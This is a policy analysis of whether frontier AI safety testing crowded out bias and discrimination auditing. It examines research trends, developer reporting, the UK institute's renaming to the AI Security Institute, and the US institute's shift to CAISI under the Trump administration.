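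Displacement also requires a shared pool of researchers, and AI safety and ethics share fewer people than one might expect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. A fairness specialist who never works with safety researchers is less likely to switch to testing whether models can help make viruses. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had done work that touched both subjects, and they could move between them fairly easily.

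The evidence from inside the companies is less reassuring. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment, meaning work to make models behave as people intend, and on testing models before release. They gave less attention to bias over time, while university researchers kept studying it. Neither group gave much attention to deployed systems. A keyword search for marketing, advertising, hiring and recruiting found about 5 company papers and 16 university papers, after adjustment for shared authorship.

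This pattern fits the displacement claim better than anything in the conference counts, because the same companies employed the researchers doing both the work that grew and the work that shrank. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. Their counts cannot separate these two causes, since a model that follows instructions is a better product and a company with no interest in extinction would still pay for alignment research. The sorting may also exaggerate the decline, because each paper could go into only one category and a paper that tested a model for bias might count as testing rather than as work on bias.

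### What developers and outsiders test

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. They scored each from 0 to 3 on how thoroughly it reported evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 enough detail to understand the result in context.

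Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The sampling method probably explains part of that gap. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias was included because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. Even so, most of the detailed public evidence on bias in these models comes from people who did not build them.

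The developers' scores also changed over time. Reuel and colleagues give them by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of models gives these yearly averages:

| Year of release | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance across groups | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
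| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Reporting on bias fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, just after the Bletchley summit made frontier testing a government priority. That timing fits the displacement claim, but other trends in the data do not. Reporting on unequal performance, the closest measure here to a bias audit, rose slightly over the same period. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, mostly before the summit. In the third quarter of 2025, the bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09, although frontier testing had not declined. The 1.09 figure is based on only 11 models, and the mix of developers changes from quarter to quarter. Comparisons within one company are more reliable, and some show a decline. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely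 for its most recent release in the sample.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from model developers about the reasons. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others said that bias depends too much on context to test well, or that they lacked research staff. These interviewees did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities in their explanations, although one would expect a shortage of staff if the two kinds of testing competed.

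Businesses that use AI show a similar shift. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. The share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, and on cybersecurity from 53% to 61%, while the share working on national security stayed below 10%. Employers seem to have turned towards ordinary business problems, with little attention to catastrophic risks.

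Reuel and colleagues cannot say whether social-impact testing fell because dangerous-capability testing grew. They left out the joint evaluations that developers carry out with bodies such as the UK institute and METR, an independent evaluator, because those concern subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. Without a matching count of dangerous-capability tests, their data cannot show a trade-off between the two.

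Stanford HAI puts tests for bias and for dangerous capabilities in one table, which covers seven leading models of late 2025 and nine public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. The benchmarks include BBQ, which measures social bias; WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons; and Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Almost every entry is empty, for weapons and hacking as well as for bias. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the nine. Nearly all the developers did report results on general capability benchmarks, such as tests of coding and reasoning. In shared public benchmarks, then, dangerous-capability testing has not replaced bias testing, because developers report little of either. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run internal tests that never appear in such a table, and much frontier testing is internal.

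Public test questions even lean towards present-day harms. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code for general-purpose AI. BBQ alone supplied 58,492 of them. No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

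That is weaker evidence of attention to bias than it looks. Once someone has written a bias benchmark, running it again costs very little, whereas the virus trial by Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks. A company could run all of BBQ on every model and still spend nearly its whole testing budget on weapons and cyberattacks. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although they found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it. And BBQ tests a model's answers to set questions; it does not check whom an employer's screening tool rejects.

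### Shared concern and limited time

People who think the two causes are complementary can find a fair amount of support in this evidence. Different worries about AI seem to rise together, or at least not to reduce each other. The attention that extinction warnings attract may come from subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who learns that developers cannot fully control their models may be readier to believe that a hiring tool is unfair. Narayanan extended the point to politics, arguing that the groups campaigning on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

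The counter-reply is that concern can grow much more easily than working time. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in Noema in 2023 that a focus on extinction could distract regulators, other AI researchers and the public from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They reasoned that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not test this argument. If all ten people on a testing team become twice as worried about both bias and bioweapons, and six of them move to bioweapons, only four remain to work on bias. The extra concern helps only if it persuades somebody to hire more people.

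Adding legislative time is harder than hiring more staff. A committee has a fixed number of sitting days, so a hearing on loss of control takes a day that could have gone to algorithms used in benefits decisions. But a single bill can cover both, and a scare about one kind of AI may lead lawmakers to take up a bill they would not otherwise have considered.

How much the two kinds of work compete therefore depends on how quickly the pool can grow. At the big AI conferences, it grew fast enough that the numbers of fairness and safety papers both doubled. In a company's research group, it grows when managers see a commercial reason, and the interviews suggest they seldom see one for work on bias. A public body has a budget and a list of tasks that ministers can rewrite, so a new priority can take staff from an old one within months, regardless of public opinion.

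## The UK institute: from testing for discrimination to excluding bias

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to test frontier models, including for discrimination. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is the clearest case of a public body losing an official mandate to look for a present-day harm, though the institute was already doing little of this work before ministers ruled it out.

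### The founding mandate

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that ran the institute, published the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. The paper named four areas for early tests. Three covered the summit's main concerns: dual-use capabilities, such as knowledge that helps someone make a weapon; the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control. Biased outputs and systemic discrimination were two of the six subjects in the remaining area, societal impacts. The others were psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.

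DSIT expected AI's existing harms to grow as more people used the technology, so it wanted tests of societal impact before and after a model's release. The later tests would draw on usage data and incident reports. DSIT's list of possible projects included tools for finding bias in training data and a process for the public to report harms from deployed systems. That process could have given affected communities a way to reach an institute that otherwise dealt mostly with companies and technical experts.

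From the start, the institute was not a regulator and would study only the most advanced systems, which left out most hiring and benefits software. Under its founding paper, it would check general-purpose models for discrimination, something few auditors had done before 2023.

### The career-advice test

The institute carried out such a check almost immediately, in the demonstration that Matt Clifford described to MPs after the summit. It published the details the following February (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

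Researchers invented teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities. They varied each teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. A language model played the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommended a career based on what it had learned about the teenager. If the advice changes when only the parents' jobs change, the model is responding to class.

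For a teenager interested in French and history, the model's recommendations were:

| Parents | Diplomat | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| More affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

If "diplomat" counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 13/93, or about 0.14, far below the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths rule. The comparison is rough, because that rule deals with race, sex and ethnic group in employment, and British equality law does not protect social class. The institute reported that the teenager's sex could also affect the advice, but gave no figures.

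The test is in effect a correspondence study with a chatbot in place of the employer. The same publication describes a capability evaluation, in which language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That knowledge leads to harm only if somebody misuses it. Biased career advice can do harm without a malicious user or any further advance in AI, because teenagers were already asking chatbots what to do after school. The researchers chose careers because the possible damage, lower earnings, is concrete and measurable. The test was therefore an audit of an advanced general-purpose model for a present-day harm.

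The test is weak evidence of how common the problem is, though. The teenagers were fictional, and the institute published one striking profile without naming the model or giving the number of runs. It also warned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to be robust research. In a second test for bias, the institute repeated an earlier academic study of image generators with newer models. Picture quality had improved but the stereotypes remained, and in some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

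### How the work faded

In the publication that described the bias test, the AI Safety Institute also announced that it was changing direction and would now test models in the areas where it could add most value. These areas still included societal impacts, but the institute now described them as how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, and no longer named bias. Its future societal work would concentrate on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it.

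Staffing changed at the same time. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, announced in *Third progress report* (2024) that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the societal work. Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team, would not continue as a research director, partly to pursue other projects. Her departure is weak evidence of a change in priorities, since David Krueger, an academic who campaigns on AI safety, left too. The way the institute measured its hiring progress may matter more. Hogarth said the core measure was the team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which had risen from 150 to 168 in about three months. A specialist who had spent ten years auditing credit scores would presumably have added little to that total.

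The institute's published work after that contains little sign of bias testing. In May 2024 it released results on cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from February 2024 until just before the renaming, and neither the titles nor the short summaries mention bias, discrimination or fairness. This is a crude check, because the career-advice test appeared under the title "Our approach to evaluations", and the institute publishes only some of its results. The institute did retain some interest in bias in its grants. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it had invited applications on subjects including AI reinforcing social biases in transport and emergency services.

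Most of this narrowing happened under the Conservatives, before Labour won the July 2024 election and before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Neither event can explain why bias had moved down the list by February 2024.

### The renaming

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

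Ten days later, in the written statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) explained the change as a better description of what the institute had already been doing. Readers can compare his wording with earlier accounts of the mandate, including Sunak's, which appears in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

| Date | Speaker or publisher | Words about the institute's work |
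|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sunak, quoted by The Independent | "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation", up to the most extreme |
| November 2023 | DSIT | Tests will investigate "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | "a particular focus on assessing and quantifying psychological and epistemic impacts" |
| 14 February 2025 | UK government | "It will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" |
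| 24 February 2025 | Kyle | Security risks are "the priorities they have always focussed on" |

Kyle also said in the February announcement that the institute's work "won't change". This is consistent with the exclusion of bias if the bias work had already stopped, as the list of publications suggests. Hogarth supported Kyle, saying that the focus had been on security from the start. The government later gave another reason. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs and peers that AI increasingly had implications for national security and that the new name had probably helped with recruitment. He added that this was second-hand, because the decision came before his appointment.

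### Two different objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the removal of bias from the mandate. He told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through its AI institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

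The AI Now Institute, which had criticised the Bletchley summit, made a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), did not mention bias in a statement on the renaming. Khlaaf was concerned that armed forces and security agencies were adopting frontier models with serious weaknesses, which attackers can exploit, and that attackers can also extract sensitive training data from these models. Khlaaf warned that a superficial check by the UK institute could make these systems look ready when they were not, and wanted rigorous safety evaluation, insulated from partnerships with the industry. The government had announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the UK institute tests, in the same press release.

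Khlaaf was asking for deeper audits of frontier models, while Birtwistle wanted the institute to keep a subject it was dropping. The two demands are compatible, and not all critics of the renaming thought frontier auditing had gone too far.

### The programmes that were supposed to cover bias

The government answered that others were dealing with bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and giving others justified confidence in them.

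A division of labour like this can make sense. The institute's founders argued that some national security tests require secret knowledge, so only governments can run them. Universities and charities can test public chatbots for bias. But the case for dividing the work this way depends on the other programmes existing and lasting.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge did useful work. It was older than the institute, so ministers had not created it to take over the institute's role. In October 2023, the challenge offered up to £130,000 a project from a total of £400,000, according to Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). The Open University, one of the winners, says the organisers chose four of 75 submissions. The final sum was a little over £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025).

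One project came close to the test that the institute had abandoned. Coefficient Systems, a software company, and its partner Bays Consulting examined how nine language models rank job applicants. They used a language model to write nearly identical CVs for four jobs and gave the CVs names associated with different ethnic groups and sexes. Each model then ranked the candidates 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineering post. Averaging across jobs could hide these biases. If a model picks women 1.25 times as often as men for one job and 0.8 times as often for another, the average is about 1.03, which looks like nearly equal treatment.

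The other projects studied systems built for particular uses:

- King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest, using more than 10,000 patient records. It worked less well for patients with short medical records, who included younger people and emergency admissions, and its training data reflected past failures to identify cardiac arrest in women.
- The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts which students need help. The system supports over 200,000 students.
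- The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. It found no significant gap between statements about the Global North and the Global South, although the model's results on real news were inconsistent.

DSIT concluded that every project had detected some bias, which is a generous reading of the FinBERT result. Still, the programme produced more published evidence about discrimination than the institute ever had. Kyle told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that the department was supporting this work "through the Fairness Innovation Challenge", but the Challenge ended the next month. DSIT's *Fairness Innovation Challenge KCL* (2025), a notice of a £37,040 contract with King's College London, gives an end date of 31 March, five weeks after his statement. The department published the findings that December and offered them as a foundation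 for future work, but it did not announce a second round in its conclusions.

Work on assurance has lasted longer, but it is only indirectly about bias. In July 2026 a government-backed consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on making AI auditing a recognised profession, as Penketh reported for BCS in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Trained auditors might make bias audits cheaper and better, but training them does not oblige any employer to hire one. The launch coincided with a new prime minister's decision to abolish DSIT, and BCS was still waiting to learn which department would take responsibility for the consortium. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

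That leaves ordinary law and the regulators who enforce it. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations using AI remain answerable for discrimination, and that public bodies also have a duty to consider equality. The law therefore still applied after the institute's mandate changed, but most of it applies after a system is in use. Narayan also said he had not seen a single analysis of where AI regulation has gaps, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that regulators at an earlier session asked for more money and closer cooperation. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it.

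One case raised in the hearing was an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud, which produced discriminatory results. Lord Murray, a member of the committee, said the government learned of this because campaigning organisations had challenged it. Narayan could not remember whether the algorithm was an AI model or a simple statistical formula, but either way it was unlikely to count as frontier AI, so the institute would probably not have caught the problem even under its original mandate.

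### Social harms still on the institute's agenda

The institute continued to work on social harms after it was renamed. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, includes human influence and societal resilience among its six risk areas. The human influence team studies whether AI systems can persuade or deceive their users, or form one-sided emotional bonds with them. It has since published research on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

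Crime takes up more of the AI Security Institute's work than before. The institute has developed a way to measure how much models help with fraud and cybercrime, and in December 2025 it set out how it works with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These are present-day harms with identifiable victims. The resilience team was also partly a response to harm that had already happened, and the institute cites chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm.

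The agenda does not list discrimination among its risks. The omission is most noticeable in the plans for societal resilience, which prioritise sectors where AI most affects people's lives and where they cannot easily control or consent to its use. Hiring and benefits fit that description well, but the risks that follow include overreliance on AI, unstable markets, unreliable health information and job losses, but not unequal treatment. The human influence team planned to study whether career advice from AI helps or harms the person who receives it. In 2023 the institute had asked whether poorer teenagers got worse career advice than richer ones. A study of average effects on wellbeing could find the advice helpful overall and miss that difference.

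The AI Security Institute's later posts fit the agenda. It lists 72 from the renaming to late October 2026 and, as before, none has bias, discrimination or fairness in its title or summary. The government presents the institute's field as defence. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of measures with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Debate about the institute has also shifted to other questions. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider it highly effective but note that it cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

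### Crowded out, or ruled out?

Frontier work may have crowded out bias work at the institute. The best evidence is from February 2024, when the institute had about two dozen researchers and more possible subjects than it could cover. It chose weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous systems, and moved its societal work towards psychology. Both kinds of work drew on the same researchers, and some of their effort does seem to have moved from bias to frontier risks.

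The counterfactual test is harder to pass. Without the push for frontier testing there would have been no institute, and so no career-advice test. In the earlier formula, D = C − B, B is about zero because the institute now does little or no bias work. C is also about zero unless the government would have spent the money or the researchers' time on bias somewhere else. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had 71 unsuccessful applicants, so there were enough people willing to do the work, and the government might have supported more of it. But it opened that programme in the weeks before Bletchley, when it was already intensely interested in frontier risk, and there is no sign that it had planned a larger one.

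Crowding out also explains the events of 2025 poorly. By then the institute was adding teams and taking on work on criminal misuse and societal resilience, and a test like the one on career advice takes few resources. A staff shortage could explain doing less work on bias, but it hardly explains announcing that the institute would do none.

The institute's work on loss of control survived its turn to national security and then grew. This counts against a second reading, in which the turn narrowed work on both bias and the more speculative frontier risks. That reading looked right at first because, as Meyer noticed, AI escaping human control was missing from the announcement. But Kyle raised that risk in the statement ten days later, the research agenda had a whole section on it, and in February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 projects on alignment. Security alone also can't explain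 which social harms stayed in the institute's work, since sycophancy and emotional attachment to chatbots are no closer to national defence than a biased hiring recommendation is.

Bias stood out in early 2025 because it was politically charged. The announcement paired it with freedom of speech, which was not one of the founding paper's four test areas but was central to American conservatives' complaints about AI. The announcement came in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI. Meyer saw the new mission as part of a strategy of aligning with the Trump administration, which changed its own institute later that year. The timing supports this view, but the evidence is circumstantial and no minister has said so.

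Most likely, the institute's small team neglected bias in 2024 because other work competed for its time, and in 2025 ministers made that neglect policy, probably for political reasons. Little auditing was lost, since the institute had published only two modest pieces of work on bias. Losing the mandate matters more because the institute has access to unreleased models. Any university can repeat the career-advice test on a public chatbot, but it cannot test a model before its release, when the results could still influence the version that teenagers will use.

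## The US institute and the change of government in 2025

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Less than fifteen months later, Donald Trump took office after his party had campaigned against the executive order behind the institute. His administration dropped the words "safety" and "fairness" at the same time, but kept testing frontier models for dangerous skills. The biggest changes in the United States came after an election, whereas the British institute had mostly stopped looking for bias before Britain held its own. Comparing the two countries makes it easier to distinguish the effects of frontier auditing from those of party politics.

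### The original assignment

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) was an open invitation to companies, universities and non-profit organisations to help the agency develop ways of measuring whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy, "particularly for the most advanced AI systems". Members had to offer expertise in at least one of 17 areas, including AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and "socio-technical methodologies". In a press release, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she expected "impacted communities" to work alongside agencies and companies (NIST, 2023).

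Fairness was much less prominent in the consortium's tasks. NIST set nine, including benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, secure development of general-purpose models, and better red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. None mentioned discrimination. The closest was to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", which is too vague to show whether discrimination was included.

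The agreement that members signed was more specific, and strongly encouraged them to contribute technical work on discriminatory behaviour in AI models relating to gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) reports that the institute's strategy also covered risks to individual rights, alongside national security and public safety. The institute therefore had a mandate to look at discrimination, though a fairly loose one that relied heavily on outsiders.

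The institute did not use that mandate in its best-known test. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. The American institute found that Claude solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best model it was compared with. Neither institute reported a test for discrimination, although such tests are cheap to run.

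The consortium grew to about 280 organisations, and its members may have done more work on fairness. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell how much fairness work the members did or how much of it stopped in 2025.

### ARIA and effects on real users

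The federal work closest to an audit of present-day harm was ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a separate NIST programme that began in spring 2024. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence and government technology, ARIA's results were supposed to inform the safety institute over time. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) contrasts the programme with capability evaluations. ARIA was meant to observe which risks, including harmful bias, occur when people use an AI application, how they occur and whom they affect.

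NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) describes three levels of testing. At the simplest level, testers give an application scripted prompts. At the second, red teamers try to break its safeguards. At the third, ordinary people use it in realistic settings in field tests. NIST envisaged several thousand participants for these field tests, some in control groups.

An average score can hide which people a system fails. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their benefits, and it gives correct answers to 95% of the 800 who are fluent in English and 70% of the 200 who are not. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a test that used only prompts written by fluent speakers would show 95%. A large field test could reveal the gap between the two groups.

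Five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, and testers tried them in three harmless scenarios that stood in for serious risks. According to the full report, NIST (2025), a chatbot that gave away the ending of a television series stood in for one that leaks private or dangerous information, and a travel planner stood in for systems that confidently state falsehoods. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, "such as harmful bias". A planner that suggests peanuts to someone with a nut allergy has failed that person, but such failures need not be more common for one race or sex than another. NIST's example scores cover only validity and reliability, and do not compare groups of users.

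The pilot supports the case for testing with people. On a scale of 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, one meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts but only 2.80 in field tests. A television chatbot scored 2.29 on scripted prompts but 4.29 in the field. These are examples from a small exercise in which seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, but they suggest that scripted tests can either overstate or understate risk.

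ARIA also continued after the change of government. Its pilot report came out in November 2025, ten months into Trump's term, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### The agreement of March 2025

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and signed his own, which called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Early in March NIST sent the consortium's members a new version of their research agreement, whose contents WIRED first reported. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) describes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the previous version's encouragement to work on discriminatory behaviour.

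The phrase "human flourishing" apparently passed from the Republican Party's platform for the 2024 election into a research contract within months. The platform, as quoted by The National, promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI, and to support development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

The institute was also in danger. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes news reports in February that the government was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at staff on probation, who still made up most of the institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. At that point, people worried about catastrophe had as much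 reason for alarm as people worried about discrimination.

### What survived the renaming

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, assess international competition and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship.

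None of the tasks mentions fairness. A focus on "demonstrable" risks is an odd reason to leave it out, since the evidence that AI systems discriminate was at least as strong as the evidence that a chatbot had helped anyone make a chemical weapon. Lutnick seems to have chosen risks for their relevance to national security rather than for how well researchers had documented them.

In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One is a revived group on chemical and biological security. Another supports ARIA by developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A third has "Bias Effects" in its name, but it will work with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its purpose is to make language models dependable for intelligence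 analysts.

By October 2026 NIST had cut its list of wanted expertise from 17 areas to 11. Gone are AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, while security vulnerabilities are new. (The remaining entries mostly refer to "super intelligence", which has been the administration's name for all AI since September.)

Red teaming is no longer on the list, but ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes it as one of CAISI's main activities, along with testing highly capable models before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits both governments' testers with materially improving the security of its systems. So the administration mostly changed the vocabulary for safety work. The loss looks more substantial for fairness, because neither CAISI's tasks nor the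 published aims of the six groups cover unequal treatment.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The administration continued to talk about bias but changed what it meant by the word. In the earlier consortium agreement, a biased model was one that treated people differently because of characteristics such as race or age. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed in July, mainly addresses political slant in a model's answers. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires accuracy and candour about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

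The order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) concepts, and DEI as a source of distortion in AI. A researcher under the old agreement might have checked whether a model had absorbed unconscious bias from its training data, but under the new order a model built around that concept could itself be considered biased.

The tests differ accordingly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on carrying out the order, gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation. A tester might write 100 pairs of requests, with each pair asking for the best arguments on opposite sides of a policy such as the minimum wage. If the model fully answers 95 of the requests for left-wing arguments and 80 of those for right-wing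 arguments, the gap is 15 percentage points. To look for unequal outcomes, the tester would instead use matched CVs, as Coefficient Systems did in Britain.

| | Unequal outcomes | Political slant |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester varies | The person, such as the name on a CV | The viewpoint in the request |
| What the tester compares | Decisions or recommendations | Tone, completeness and refusals |
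| Yardstick | An impact ratio, often with 0.8 as a rough threshold | None that is widely agreed |
| Who bears the harm | The applicant, patient or claimant | The reader, and perhaps public debate |

A model could pass either test and fail the other. A model that argues both sides of every policy equally well might still rank Black job applicants lower, and a program that only scores CVs produces no political opinions to measure.

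The two meanings overlap. One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when asked to do the same for other races. This comparison is in effect a small correspondence study, and an auditor of the older type should have reported the same failure.

Testing models for political slant is also legitimate, though difficult. The technologist Neil Sahota asked in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) whether advice on measles vaccination now counts as political. If it does, a model that treated both sides equally would be neutral but less truthful. Scholars cited in the same report said there was no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. A rule against intentional slant may therefore apply to very few models, even if some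 do lean one way.

So far the order has produced more paperwork than testing. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave instructions for its contracts. At a minimum, vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, model documentation, help for users and a way to report violations. They don't have to compare outcomes between groups, though agencies may choose to ask for the results of bias evaluations.

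### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

Most federal work against algorithmic discrimination had never depended on the safety institute. In spring 2023, before the institute existed, the EEOC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised to use their existing powers against AI harms, according to the Biden White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The same document describes separate work on cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the government was pursuing both kinds of concern at once.

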